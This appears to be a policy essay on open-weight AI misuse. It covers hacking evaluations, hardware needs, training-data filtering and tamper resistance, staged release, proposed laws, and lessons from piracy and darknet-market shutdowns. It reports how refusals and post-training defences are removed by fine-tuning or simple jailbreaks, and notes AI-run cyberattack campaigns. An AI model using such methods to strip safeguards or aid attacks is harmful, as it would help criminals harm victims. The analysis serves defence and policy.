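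The same calculation applies to newer closed models. In December 2026, UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that the two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest range in every run they completed. This range has stronger security than The Last Ones and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. UK AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, there were no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra on September 3, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI starts rolling out its next-generation GPT-6 Astra model* (2026). Adding 4 to 7 months to that date gives a comparable open-weight model between January and April 2027.

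UK AISI's July study warns against relying on this kind of projection. GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro matched closed models from February 2026 or earlier. In April, Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that UK AISI had seen. The study says its result does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat those jumps. GPT-6 Astra is a further jump. The gap was measured while closed models were improving more slowly, and it could widen if the new abilities are hard to copy, or shrink if open-weight developers learn to produce them.

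Developers' choices also affect the gap. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot removed hacking material from the training data of its October model, which lowered the model's score on one hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, still far above its predecessor's 33%. A developer that removed more, or stopped publishing weights, could make the date wrong by much more than a few months.

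### What fits on a home computer

Only people with suitable machines can run the open-weight models in these tests locally. Forkast gives the size of Kimi K3's weights as 1.4 terabytes, which is four bits for each of its 2.8 trillion parameters. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a leading graphics card for gaming, has 32 gigabytes of memory. The table shows how many of these cards are needed to hold the weights of each of four models at four bits per parameter. Running a model takes additional memory for the text it is processing.

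| Model | Parameters | Memory for weights | RTX 5090 cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A typical home-sized model | 30 billion | 15 GB | 1 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 120 billion | 60 GB | 2 |
| GLM-5.3 | 320 billion | 160 GB | 5 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1,400 GB | 44 |

Kimi K3 therefore needs data-centre hardware. A company, a criminal group or a wealthy hobbyist could run GLM-5.3 by building a machine with several cards. Others may be able to run it slowly by keeping most of the weights in ordinary memory. Anyone else who wants to use either model has to rent a server or send requests to a company that runs it.

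Models small enough to run on a home computer are weaker than the best closed models, but the lag has been fairly short. In 2025 Somala and Emberson of Epoch AI found that a model running on a single top gaming card, which then cost less than $2,500, could match the best models of 6 to 12 months earlier. They cautioned that developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular tests, so the lag in real use may be longer. If the lag were still 6 to 12 months, models on home computers would match the general ability of April 2026's best models between October 2026 and April 2027. But this estimate comes from tests of general knowledge and reasoning, and doesn't show whether a small model could sustain a 32-step attack.

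Hardware matters less for other kinds of misuse. Image generators are usually far smaller than the leading language models, and many run on a single gaming graphics card. Small language models can write persuasive fraudulent messages, which takes much less ability than breaking into a computer system. People have been able to run models for both purposes at home for years, so the gap between open and closed models is a poor guide to how much harm people can do this way.

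### Where people have misused AI

The evidence on AI-generated abuse imagery points to local models. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds such material online and works to have it removed, has observed that offenders prefer open models. *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models* (Casper, 2025), a talk by an AI safety researcher at MIT, relays the charity's explanation that these models work offline on the offender's own device, where there are few opportunities to moderate or detect what they produce. Europol's account of offline models trained on real abuse material is consistent with this. Neither source measures what share of the imagery comes from local models. An image found online usually doesn't show which model made it, and offenders who discuss their methods may be more skilled than the rest.

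Hosted services can also produce sexual images on a very large scale, so this abuse does not require local models. In January 2026, users of Grok, xAI's chatbot, made sexualized pictures of real women and children from ordinary photographs and posted them on X. They needed no special hardware or technical skill. xAI ran the model on its own machines and could have refused the requests from the start, but it restricted the feature only after a public outcry. The operators of "nudify" apps, which turn photographs of clothed people into fake nudes, also run the models for their customers.

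The best-documented AI-assisted cyberattacks ran on hosted models. Anthropic described two separate campaigns that used Claude: an extortion campaign, which it called "vibe hacking", and an espionage campaign, which it reported in autumn 2025. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), from Booz Allen, a consultancy that sells cyber defence, describes the latter as the first large espionage operation conducted almost entirely by AI. Anthropic could report these cases because the attackers' requests passed through its own systems. Booz Allen also lists an August 2026 operation in which suspected Chinese attackers reportedly used autonomous AI against several government organizations in an Asian country. When only the victims can see an attack, they may find signs of AI use but be unable to tell whether the model was hosted or local.

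Some observers expect criminals to prefer private models. Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that no single task holds back the criminal economy of stolen access, payments and attack tools, so private AI agents that help with many tasks could transform it. This is a forecast of what GLM-5.2 and later models make possible and doesn't measure how many criminals have switched. Criminals may also see little need to switch. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks in the government tests, and Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. If a model on someone else's server will do the work, running it privately gives an attacker secrecy but isn't necessary to avoid refusals.

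There is even less evidence of how much AI-assisted fraud has moved to local models. When a local model writes a fraudulent message, the victim receives no record of how the sender produced it, and the message may look no different from one a person wrote.

### What the counts miss

It is easier to count models without safeguards than to measure how much they are used. In November 2025, Casper found about 7,000 models on Hugging Face by searching for two words that uploaders use for versions they have altered to stop refusing requests. That count is a poor guide to misuse. Several of the 7,000 may be copies of one model in different sizes or formats, and the search misses modified models without either word in their names. Some users want these versions for fiction, security research or medical questions that an overcautious model refuses to answer. Download totals are also a poor guide,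 because an automated system may download the same model many times, while a person who downloads it once can use it for years.

Evidence of use is biased toward hosted services. A provider can search its records for misuse and publish the number of accounts it has banned. Nobody holds such records for local models, so cases come to light when police seize a computer, when an offender describes the method to others, or when a victim or platform traces the output to the person who made it. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that hosted services and local models each have 1,000 cases of misuse, and that investigators detect 20% of the hosted cases and 1% of the local ones. They would record 200 hosted cases and 10 local ones, so local models would account for half of all misuse but less than 5% of recorded misuse.

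The same difference can make a move to local models look like a fall in misuse. If stricter bans led half the hosted users in the example to continue on local models instead, recorded cases would drop from 210 to 115 (100 hosted and 15 local), while total misuse would still be 2,000 cases. A fall in a provider's own figures is therefore ambiguous, since some of the people it banned may have stopped and others may have switched to local models.

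Seized computers could help distinguish these possibilities, because investigators can look for model files and their output even if no company ever saw the requests. But they aren't a random sample, since police seize the machines of people they already suspect. For abuse imagery, two organizations that study offenders have independently pointed to local models, so a substantial part of its production probably already happens on them. For hacking and fraud, the published cases establish that people misuse hosted models, but they can't show that local misuse is rare.

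## What developers can do before releasing a model

### Locked knowledge and missing knowledge

Record companies and film studios built copy protection into the discs they sold, but Biddle and colleagues argued that one unlocked copy was enough to supply everyone. Studios encrypted DVDs, for example, and in 1999 programmers published DeCSS, a short program that removed the encryption. Few of the people who later watched unlicensed films had to remove the copy protection themselves.

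Refusal training is weak protection once a developer publishes a model's weights. A model that declines to explain something has often learned it anyway, and the published weights contain that knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research finding that fine-tuning, or further training on a comparatively small set of examples, typically adds a thin "wrapper" over what a model can already do. A little more fine-tuning brings the hidden ability back. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*, dozens of examples and a few minutes are enough to undo even current methods meant to resist such tampering.

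Safeguards that keep a model from ever learning a capability are uniquely durable, according to Tse and colleagues, because no later user can reactivate a capability the model never had. Someone who wants it has to train the model further, which takes suitable material, some skill and computing time. A safeguard's tamper resistance is the amount of further training it withstands before it fails.

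The comparison with films still partly holds, because one team can teach a model what it was missing and publish that version. Leaving knowledge out makes the first modified copy harder to produce, but not later ones. How much this helps therefore depends on how many people have the material, the skill and a reason to make that first copy. There are probably few such people for biological weapons but a great many for hacking, including security professionals with honest purposes. Offenders who make abuse imagery already train models on material they possess, so gaps in the original training data are probably a small obstacle to them.

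### How developers filter training data

A language model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, when it predicts the next token in an enormous collection of text, over and over, and training software adjusts the weights after each batch of predictions. Filtering means taking documents out of that collection before pretraining starts. O'Brien and colleagues, who worked at the nonprofit laboratory EleutherAI, UK AISI and the University of Oxford, did this for biology that could help someone make a weapon. Their full procedure had five steps:

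1. They chose what the model should not know. Their guide was WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test of knowledge that is related to biological threats but harmless in itself, together with 24,453 documents on the same subjects.
2. They made a list of warning terms by having another language model pick out key terms from those documents.
3. A program searched every document in the training data for the listed terms. It passed any document with fewer than two of them without further review, which was about 92% of the total.
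4. A small AI classifier read the rest. The team had trained it on 198,184 labelled documents to tell threat-related biology from ordinary biology and general text. It gave each document a probability, and the team dropped those above a fixed threshold.
5. They trained a new model from scratch on what remained, repeating a little of the text so that it saw as much as an unfiltered model would.

Looking up words takes little computation, and it left only about one document in twelve for the classifier, which takes more. The classifier used computation equal to an estimated 0.83% of what training the model took, and the whole filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 data-centre chips.

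Deciding what to remove is harder, because a vaccine paper and a text about weaponizing a virus share much of their vocabulary. O'Brien and colleagues chose to remove too much rather than too little. Their strong filter skipped the classifier and dropped every document the word search had caught, which came to 8.42% of the main training data and 9.36% of the data for a shorter final phase. A weaker version used the classifier only in the final phase, where it dropped 4.96% of documents.

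*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) notes that unwanted passages often occur inside otherwise harmless documents. Removing whole documents therefore removes good text too, some of which developers could keep by filtering individual tokens instead.

Filtering out too much or too little training data is an expensive mistake. Casper and colleagues point out that a developer may not discover that a filter failed until the end of a long training run, and may then have to train the model again. A list of English warning terms would also miss most harmful text in other languages.

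### How well filtering withstood tampering

O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each, some on filtered data and some on unfiltered data. To simulate an attack, they then trained the models further on text about biological threats, for up to 10,000 steps (rounds of adjustments to the weights) and 300 million tokens. The filtered models substantially resisted this training throughout, and withstood more than ten times as much further training as models with defences added afterwards. The researchers saw no loss on tests of unrelated abilities.

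Those 300 million tokens are about 1/1,800 of the models' pretraining data. The experiment therefore shows that a small group with modest resources would have trouble restoring the knowledge, but not that a well-funded laboratory would. For some subjects, the attacker's main difficulty may be finding enough good text.

The models were also weak by current standards. The team stopped training once the unfiltered model answered half the WMDP-Bio questions correctly, when guessing would get a quarter right. Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many parameters. Casper and colleagues consider it unclear whether larger models, which learn more from less text, need more thorough filtering. The little evidence available suggests they don't. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) describes experiments from the same year in which Rathi and Radford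 found that filtering reduced performance on the unwanted subject more in larger models. Their largest model had 1.8 billion parameters, so the trend would have to hold at far larger sizes to settle the question.

O'Brien and colleagues found that filtered models can still use dangerous information when the relevant text is supplied along with a question, as a search tool would do. A user who runs a filtered model at home can supply such text by connecting the model to the web or to a folder of documents. Filtering still helps against a user who doesn't know what to look for, since the model can't point out a step that was missing from its training data. It helps much less where a clear guide is already online.

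Developers of biological AI models have filtered viral data out of their training sets. Evo 2, a genome model, was trained without the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes humans, other animals and plants. ESM3-open, a protein model, was trained without a large set of viral proteins. Because nobody had measured how much further training it takes to restore the ability lost to filtering in such models, the protein study was designed to measure this in models of several sizes.

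Filtering training data has had mixed results in general language models. Casper and colleagues cite one study in which filtering the data for OpenAI's gpt-oss made no useful difference. They conclude that filtering can work for whole scientific or technical fields but has done little against narrow scientific topics or general tendencies such as toxicity. Developers rarely publish how much data they removed or how much computation they used to do it, so it is hard to tell whether poor results come from the method or from how it was carried out.

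### Defences added during and after training

Post-training defences are applied to a model that already has dangerous knowledge. One of them, circuit breaking, trains small additional sets of weights that act on the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while processing text. These weights leave the activations unchanged when the text is harmless and scramble them when it is dangerous. A variant called latent adversarial training also disturbs the activations during training to provoke the unwanted behaviour, and teaches the model to behave well anyway.

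In experiments by O'Brien and colleagues, filtering and post-training defences suppressed the biological knowledge about equally well until the model was trained further. Earlier studies had consistently undone post-training defences within several hundred training steps, and often within a few dozen.

Unlike filtering, circuit breaking also acts on dangerous text that a user supplies, so O'Brien and colleagues combined the two. But none of the defences they tested, alone or together, resisted an attacker who trained the model further and then gave it such text.

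A newer approach suppresses knowledge during pretraining. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) filtered medical text out of the training data and, at intervals during pretraining, adjusted the weights to make the model worse at predicting medical text, the reverse of ordinary training. To bring a billion-parameter model up to the level of an unfiltered one, an attacker would need more than 20 times as much medical text as after filtering alone. The method also weakened some of the knowledge the model was meant to keep, but the trade-off improved in larger models.

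If that result holds for larger models, the first modified copy would be considerably more expensive to make. However, medicine was a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and few developers would want to sell a model that is bad at medicine. The method has not yet been shown to suppress a narrow subject while leaving related subjects intact.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the problem of hacking skills

Hacking is also closely related to other subjects. According to Constantin, Kimi K3.1 Pro, the October 2026 model that Moonshot trained without cyberattack material, scored 81% on a hacking test, compared with 90.5% without that exclusion and 33% for its predecessor.

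The removal therefore took away 9.5 points of a 57.5-point improvement, or about a sixth. If the score is the share of tasks completed, the removal also doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%. That may matter to an attacker who needs one of the tasks it now fails. Still, Moonshot's filtered model was far better at hacking than the unfiltered one it replaced.

The likely reason is that hacking consists largely of ordinary programming skills. A model has to understand what a program does to find a flaw, and write working code to exploit it. It can learn both skills from bug reports, software manuals and millions of ordinary programs. Removing those from the training data as well would ruin the model as a programming assistant, which is what many customers want. Virology is easier to leave out because most customers would never notice it was missing.

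One company's score on one test can't show how much filtering training data could limit a model's hacking skill. Moonshot may have removed only the most obvious material, and a stricter filter might have reduced the model's skill further. The score also measures only what the model can do as released, not how quickly someone could train the missing skill back in. Filtering is at a disadvantage here compared with biology, because security researchers publish descriptions of flaws and attacks every day, lawfully and for good reasons.

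Such filtering also limits defenders. Attackers and defenders need the same skill to find flaws, and Casper and colleagues list separating offensive from defensive ability as an open problem. A company that uses a filtered open-weight model to check its own software may miss flaws that a criminal finds with a different model.

### Testing for the worst case

Safeguards may fail after release, so the developer needs to know what the model could do without them. Ordinary safety tests measure how often the finished model gives harmful answers. The results are a reasonable guide to what users will get from a hosted model, but a determined user of an open-weight model will run a version with the safeguards removed, which these tests don't cover.

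In a worst-case test, the testers have the model's weights. They remove its refusals, train it further on the subject being tested, connect it to useful tools and measure what it can do. The UK AI Security Institute calls such testing a crucial step before any open release, and its safeguards researchers rate full-access audits and the filtering of training data as two of the most important techniques.

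Testing an open model's abilities is useful even if criminals can remove its guardrails, because those abilities determine how much its answers would help them. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* describes a common objection to testing open models, which is that a model may pass its tests with its guardrails in place, but criminals will use a version without them. In the article's example, Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI asked a modified Chinese model for help with starting a pandemic, and the model answered. Cases like this are a good reason not to rely on tests of the guardrails.

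Even a careful test gives only a lower limit on what a model can do. Testers have a few weeks and a budget, while users have years and can add tools that did not exist during testing. A cautious developer would leave a margin between the capability the tests found and the level it considers dangerous, but nobody has a reliable way to set its width.

Most developers can still decide for themselves whether to test. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report for the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, describes how OpenAI promised to check its 2025 open-weight model against its internal framework for severe risks before release, then postponed the release, citing safety concerns. The report says this might set a useful precedent but notes that the checks were voluntary and that no outsider oversaw them. Around the same time, Meta released its most advanced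 models without any public assessment against its own safety framework.

### Staged release and withheld weights

A developer can choose a release option between complete secrecy and a public download. These options differ in how much the developer can learn about the model's use and how much access it can later withdraw.

| Stage | Who holds the weights | What the developer can learn | What it can still take back |
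|---|---|---|---|
| Testing inside the company | Developer | What the model can do, including after deliberate modification | Everything |
| Hosted access for selected users | Developer | How known users apply it | All access |
| Hosted access for the public | Developer | Common kinds of misuse and ways around the safeguards | All access |
| Weights for approved recipients | Developer and recipients | What recipients choose to report | New copies only, and recipients may leak theirs |
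| Public weights | Anyone | What outsiders publish or report | Its own download page |

Staged release means moving down this table slowly and stopping if something goes wrong. Developers learn the most from the hosted stages, when many people are using the model and developers can still see what those people do and change the release plan. They learn less about people who are waiting for the weights to avoid being monitored.

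Chinese developers have recently planned to host models only briefly before releasing the weights, with at most 11 days for Moonshot's Kimi K3 and two weeks for Z.AI's GLM-5.3. Two weeks may be enough to find a common way around a model's refusals, but better refusals do little once people can modify the weights. It is too short to retrain a large model on filtered data. A delay is more useful if defenders can use the model during that time, for instance to find and repair software flaws before attackers have access to it.

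Developers could also publish a less capable version and keep the full one on their own servers. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* notes that some training techniques have an advantage over filtering because they produce two models at once, one with a dangerous ability for trusted users and one without it. Developers could offer the second for download, but they would still need to test its resistance to tampering.

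Withholding the weights is the strongest measure a single developer can take. It keeps every part of provider oversight in place but sacrifices the privacy, research and competition that open weights make possible. Its effect is temporary if someone else publishes a comparable model. For hacking, the measured lag of four to seven months is roughly how long one company could delay open access to a given capability by withholding its model, and there would be no delay if an equally capable open model were already available.

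Özcan and colleagues compare two models from 2025. Anthropic had warned that its closed model Opus 4 might carry a high risk of helping people make weapons of mass destruction. An updated version of DeepSeek's open-weight R1 scored higher than Opus 4 on general benchmarks. The comparison shows how two developers with similar models could reach opposite decisions, with no common standard for judging which was right. It doesn't prove that R1 was as dangerous as Opus 4, because general benchmarks don't measure skill with weapons.

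### Whether the law should limit publication

Such uneven decisions are the main argument for a legal rule. Nobody can reverse a release, so a government that wants a say in it must have one beforehand. Several American proposals would provide for such a say in some form. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that in September 2026 Senate negotiators wanted to impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models.

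In the House of Representatives, two Democrats and a Republican published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on November 19, and Targeted News Service carried the announcement of a discussion draft on December 2. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) lists safety frameworks, incident reports, civil penalties and an emergency authority to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. States could adopt stricter rules. The sponsors argue that no industry should police itself. Their announcement does not mention open weights, but the emergency authority would work differently for them. A company can switch off a hosted model when ordered to, while an order to stop an open-weight model would have to come before publication, when there is less evidence of danger.

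Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill. The Brussels Times reports in *Anthropic to put forward AI safety law* (2026) that the bill would let the government block the launch of a model that risks killing or injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or an escape from its developer's control. Hashim (2026) objects in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft is much weaker than the rival FRONTIER Act and would arguably make it harder to stop a dangerous release than it is today.

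Under any threshold like Anthropic's, whether an open-weight model passes would depend on how officials test it. If they test it as its developer ships it, a model with good refusals may pass and become dangerous a day later if someone removes the refusals. If they test it after modification, it could fail while a closed model with the same abilities passes because of its filters and account checks.

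Much of the dispute over whether to restrict open models stems from this possible difference in treatment. In July 2026, while the US government was considering measures against Chinese models, Nvidia organized an open letter defending open weights. OpenAI and Google signed it a few days late, and Anthropic did not sign. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Nvidia both wanted regulators to focus on specific risks and misuse. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He proposed export controls on powerful chips, action against industrial-scale distillation (training one model on the outputs of another), and mandatory safety tests for sufficiently powerful models, open or closed.

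Masnick (2026) argued in his headline that Anthropic merely wanted to ban everything that makes open models good, and he pointed out that the company has never released one. Nvidia has a commercial interest too, since people who run their own models buy chips. Whatever either company's motives, a blanket ban would cover thousands of models that add nothing to what a criminal can already do, and would take them away from hospitals, researchers and small businesses. Supporters of a narrower rule can accept this and still want tests for the few most capable models. The remaining disagreement is about how many models would fail and whether officials can be trusted to set the threshold.

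A more practical objection is that the strongest open-weight models come from China. An American rule on publication would bind American developers, but people everywhere could still download Chinese models such as GLM-5.3. Gupta, Fuller and Speer conclude in the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* that the United States should encourage open releases and attach conditions to them. American AI companies want protection from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against security threats. Under the proposal, companies that claimed this protection would have to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, each after an independent evaluation of its risks.

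That would bring outside testing to releases that might not otherwise happen. The paper cites tests in which Chinese models were far easier to manipulate than American ones, so a safer alternative could be a real gain for ordinary businesses. It would do less to prevent deliberate misuse, because criminals can pick the least restricted model available, and each new release gives them another option. The evaluation would have to be strict enough to block a dangerous model even when a release was scheduled.

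In the United States, the First Amendment's protection of speech adds a further difficulty. Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which are government orders that forbid publication in advance. *Governing AI R&D* (2025) concludes that the amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. The argument against protecting weights is that they are billions of numbers that no person reads, and people use them to run a machine. Yet the same work treats restrictions on open release as a prior restraint. The two positions may be compatible because a release usually includes code and documentation, which are much closer to ordinary speech.

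*A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) argues that any licensing system for weights should include free-speech protections, even though their First Amendment status is unclear. *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) suggests what these protections might be. In that case, the Supreme Court required film censors to go to court promptly and carry the burden of proof. A similar rule for model weights would keep officials from stalling a release and require them to show a judge promptly why a model that nobody has yet misused is too dangerous to publish.

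These rules would apply only to future releases. A developer can slow the spread of an older model by taking down its download page, but a law passed in 2027 would leave every existing copy of GLM-5.3 working.

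## Closing and blocking sites, markets and model repositories

Closing a website doesn't affect the copies people already have, but newcomers still need somewhere to find what they want. After it closes, some of the site's users give up and others go elsewhere. If the site accounts for a share *s* of all use, and a fraction *d* of that use moves elsewhere, total use falls by *s*(1 − *d*).

Suppose a site accounts for 40% of all use, and three quarters of that use moves elsewhere when the authorities close it. Total use falls by 40% × 25%, or 10%. If the authorities instead close several sites that together account for 80% of use, fewer alternatives remain, and perhaps only half the use moves. Total use then falls by 80% × 50%, or 40%. In this example, closing twice as much of the supply has four times the effect.

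It is easy to misjudge both a site's share of use and the fraction of that use that moves elsewhere after the site closes. A site's share of files may differ from its share of use, because most files attract little interest. The fraction that moves depends on when researchers measure it, since people who give up in the first month may find another site in the sixth. It can exceed 100% if news of the closure attracts people who had never heard of the trade.

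For local models, *s* is also smaller than a repository's share of downloads. If a repository supplied 80% of a certain kind of model, but half of next year's use will come from people who already have copies, closing it can affect only 40% of that use.

### Closing and blocking file-sharing sites

Megaupload was a file host, where people stored files and shared links to them. It held 25 million gigabytes of data, including many unlicensed films, and reportedly accounted for 4% of the world's internet traffic. In January 2012 the US Department of Justice shut it down and seized its servers. In *Gone in 60 Seconds*, Danaher and Smith (2014) measured what happened to legal film sales afterward.

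Megaupload's closure affected every country at once, which left no unaffected country for comparison. The study instead compared countries where the site had been more popular with those where it had been less popular. In December 2011, nearly 17% of internet users in Spain had visited Megaupload or its sister streaming site, compared with less than 2% in the United States. If the closure led people to pay for films, sales should have risen more in Spain than in the United States, relative to each country's earlier trend.

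The 12 countries in the study fitted this prediction. For each extra percentage point of internet users who had visited Megaupload, digital film sales after the closure were about 2.5% to 3.3% higher than they would otherwise have been. Over 18 weeks, three major studios earned 6.5% to 8.5% more from digital sales and rentals. Danaher and Smith repeated the comparison for the following winter, when there was no closure, and did not find the pattern.

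Much of the contrast comes from France, Spain, Belgium and Mexico, so anything else that raised film sales in those countries in early 2012 would distort the estimate. The extra sales were also few compared with the number of people who had used Megaupload. Because the study measured purchases rather than unlicensed viewing, it doesn't show whether the other users gave up or found the films elsewhere.

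Blocking a site is milder than closing it. Internet providers stop connecting their customers to the site, but it stays online with all its files. People can still reach it through a virtual private network (VPN), which makes them appear to be in another country, or through a copy at a new address. British courts ordered six providers with 98% of the market to block The Pirate Bay in 2012, 19 more sites in 2013 and 53 more in 2014.

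In *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior*, Danaher, Hersh and colleagues (2020) studied all three rounds with data from a company that pays people to let it record their browsing. They compared heavy users of the blocked sites with light users. People who had never visited those sites lost nothing, so changes in their browsing suggest what would have happened without the blocks. The 2014 data covered 24,620 people over seven months. For 2012 and 2013, the company released only totals for ten groups of users, so those results are less precise.

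After The Pirate Bay was blocked, its heavy users turned more often to other torrent sites and to VPNs, and the researchers found no lasting rise in their use of paid streaming. The heaviest group's monthly visits to The Pirate Bay fell from 231 to 12, while its visits to other torrent sites rose only from 80 to 103. But one visit can lead to several downloads, so these people may have obtained nearly as many films as before.

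The later rounds had more effect. People who had used the blocked sites increased their visits to paid streaming services by 8% after the 2013 blocks and by 7% to 12% after the 2014 blocks. The 2014 increase was about one extra visit per person every four to six months. They also made fewer visits to unblocked unlicensed sites. The size of that fall is uncertain because heavy users' visits were already declining, and because people selected for unusually heavy use in one period tend to use less in the next.

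Closing or blocking a single site has usually achieved little. Danaher and colleagues report that Poort and colleagues found no lasting fall in unlicensed downloading after Dutch providers blocked The Pirate Bay. Aguiar and colleagues studied the closure of Kino.to, a German site that linked to films stored elsewhere. Its users moved to other unlicensed sites, new link sites appeared, and legal viewing did not rise.

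Closing a Brazilian site had a more mixed result. *From Bootleg to Binge* (Danaher, Hersh and Smith, 2025) examines MegafilmesHD, a link site with about 60 million visits a month that police closed in November 2015. In a panel of 2,557 internet users, those who had used the site made 20% more visits to similar sites after the closure, but also 6% more visits to Netflix. Students and unemployed people were less likely to turn to Netflix, perhaps because of the price. MegafilmesHD had a simple Portuguese interface and many films with Portuguese subtitles or dubbing. Closing a single site may have more effect when its rivals are much harder to use.

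TorrentFreak's *Pirate Site Blocking Boosts Legal Consumption, Research Finds* reports on a working paper that applied the British method to large rounds of blocking in India and Brazil. The table lists the paper's results alongside those of the research group's other studies.

| Action | Use of other unlicensed sites | Use of paid services |
|---|---|---|
| Megaupload closed, January 2012 | Not measured | Digital film revenue up 6.5% to 8.5% |
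| The Pirate Bay blocked, UK, 2012 | Torrent sites up | No lasting change |
| 19 sites blocked, UK, 2013 | File hosts down, no fall for torrent sites | Visits up 8% |
| 53 sites blocked, UK, 2014 | Down | Visits up 7% to 12% |
| MegafilmesHD closed, Brazil, 2015 | Similar sites up 20% | Netflix visits up 6% |
| 380 sites blocked, India, 2019 | No significant rise | Visits up 8.1% |
| 173 sites blocked, India, 2020 | No significant rise | Visits up 3.1% |
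| 174 sites blocked, Brazil, 2021 | Up | Visits up 5.2% |

### Why blocking many sites did more than blocking one

People who lose their favourite site often know another. But when dozens disappear together, they have to find an unfamiliar site, learn to use it and risk malware, and some decide that paying is less trouble.

Danaher and colleagues also considered whether the larger rounds worked by making people afraid of the law. Fear should have reduced visits to every kind of unlicensed site, but after the 2013 blocks, visits to file hosts fell and visits to the remaining torrent sites did not. Inconvenience fits this pattern better than fear, because several of the blocked sites had listed links to films on file hosts. People had trouble finding those films without the lists, which torrent users did not depend on.

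However, some of the difference between 2012 and the later years may come from better legal services rather than from the number of sites blocked. Netflix opened in Britain only in January 2012, and paid streaming was far more popular by 2013.

The effect of an action also depends on whether it removes the files or only the links to them. When Megaupload's servers went offline, links on many other sites stopped working, and anyone who wanted to rebuild the collection had to find and upload the films again. Kino.to was a list of links, which others could easily replace. Search results matter too. Danaher and colleagues cite a study by Reimers in which a private company got unlicensed e-books removed from websites and search results, and sales of those titles rose by 15%.

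It is less certain how long these effects last. The British data end three months after each round of blocks. TorrentFreak notes that a study of Kino.to found only a short-lived effect, and that an Italian study of more than two dozen sites also found that users returned to piracy. Danaher told TorrentFreak that he would like to follow people for longer, but that panels shrink quickly over time.

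All the studies in the table come from a Carnegie Mellon University research centre that receives money from the Motion Picture Association, the film studios' trade body and a leading advocate of site blocking. TorrentFreak puts the gifts at several million dollars since 2012, recently $1 million a year. The researchers say the association has no control over their work, and they published the disappointing result for The Pirate Bay. Still, the strongest evidence for blocking many sites comes from one group whose funder has a stake in the results.

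### What happens when a darknet market closes

Drug sellers have usually recovered from closures faster than the police hoped. *Lost in the Dream?* (van Wegberg and Verburgh, 2018) cites research by Soska and Christin in which total trade on darknet markets rose after police closed Silk Road and again after they closed its successor, Silk Road 2.0. Another researcher, Ladegaard, linked the rise to news coverage of the closures, and if so, the publicity brought in more trade than the closures removed.

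Closures by dishonest operators have had similar results. *Reputation Dynamics in a Market for Illicit Drugs* (2017) describes how the market Agora survived a large police operation in November 2014. In March 2015 its competitor Evolution disappeared with its customers' money, and Agora became the largest market. The pattern was similar ten years later, when BlackOps opened in the month that Abacus vanished.

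Enforcement can even make later moves easier. In *The Network of Online Stolen Data Markets*, Ouellet, Maimon and colleagues describe Ladegaard's finding that after one major disruption, markets began to verify sellers' identities from other sites, so sellers could bring their reputations to a new market. More directories of working markets also appeared, so users could find the next one more easily.

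Ouellet and colleagues tracked 979 seller names across 17 markets for stolen documents, card details and similar goods over about 12 weeks, before and after police seized a site called DarkMarket. Sellers tended to move between markets along routes that others had already taken, and the seizure did not change this. The study did not cover drug sales and would miss a seller who changed names, but its findings suggest that police could predict where many sellers will go next.

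### Operation Bayonet

In 2017 police used this predictability. The FBI was preparing to close AlphaBay, then the leading darknet market, and the Dutch police had found the servers of a smaller market, Hansa. They arranged the arrest of Hansa's administrators in Germany, copied its servers and secretly ran the market.

The FBI took AlphaBay offline in early July without announcing it, so its users could suspect an exit scam. Many fled to Hansa, which the Dutch police already controlled. The police had switched off the encryption of private messages there, which let them read delivery addresses. On July 20, after 27 days in control, they closed Hansa and announced what they had done.

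Van Wegberg and Verburgh examined whether this frightened sellers more than an ordinary closure by studying Dream Market, which became the largest market after the operation. New registrations on its forum rose from about 20 a day to more than 60. The researchers identified 220 sellers who had registered in July and August and looked them up in Grams, a search engine for darknet markets. Grams could link accounts that shared a username or a PGP key, the cryptographic key sellers use to prove their identity.

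| Earlier history of the 220 new sellers | Share |
|---|---|
| AlphaBay only | 50% |
| Hansa only | 2% |
| Both markets | 8% |
| No history that Grams could find | 40% |

Of the 131 sellers with a known history, two thirds had kept both their username and their key. Sellers from AlphaBay arrived soon after it closed. After Hansa closed, the number of sellers with no known history kept rising, but hardly any more arrived under names they had used on Hansa.

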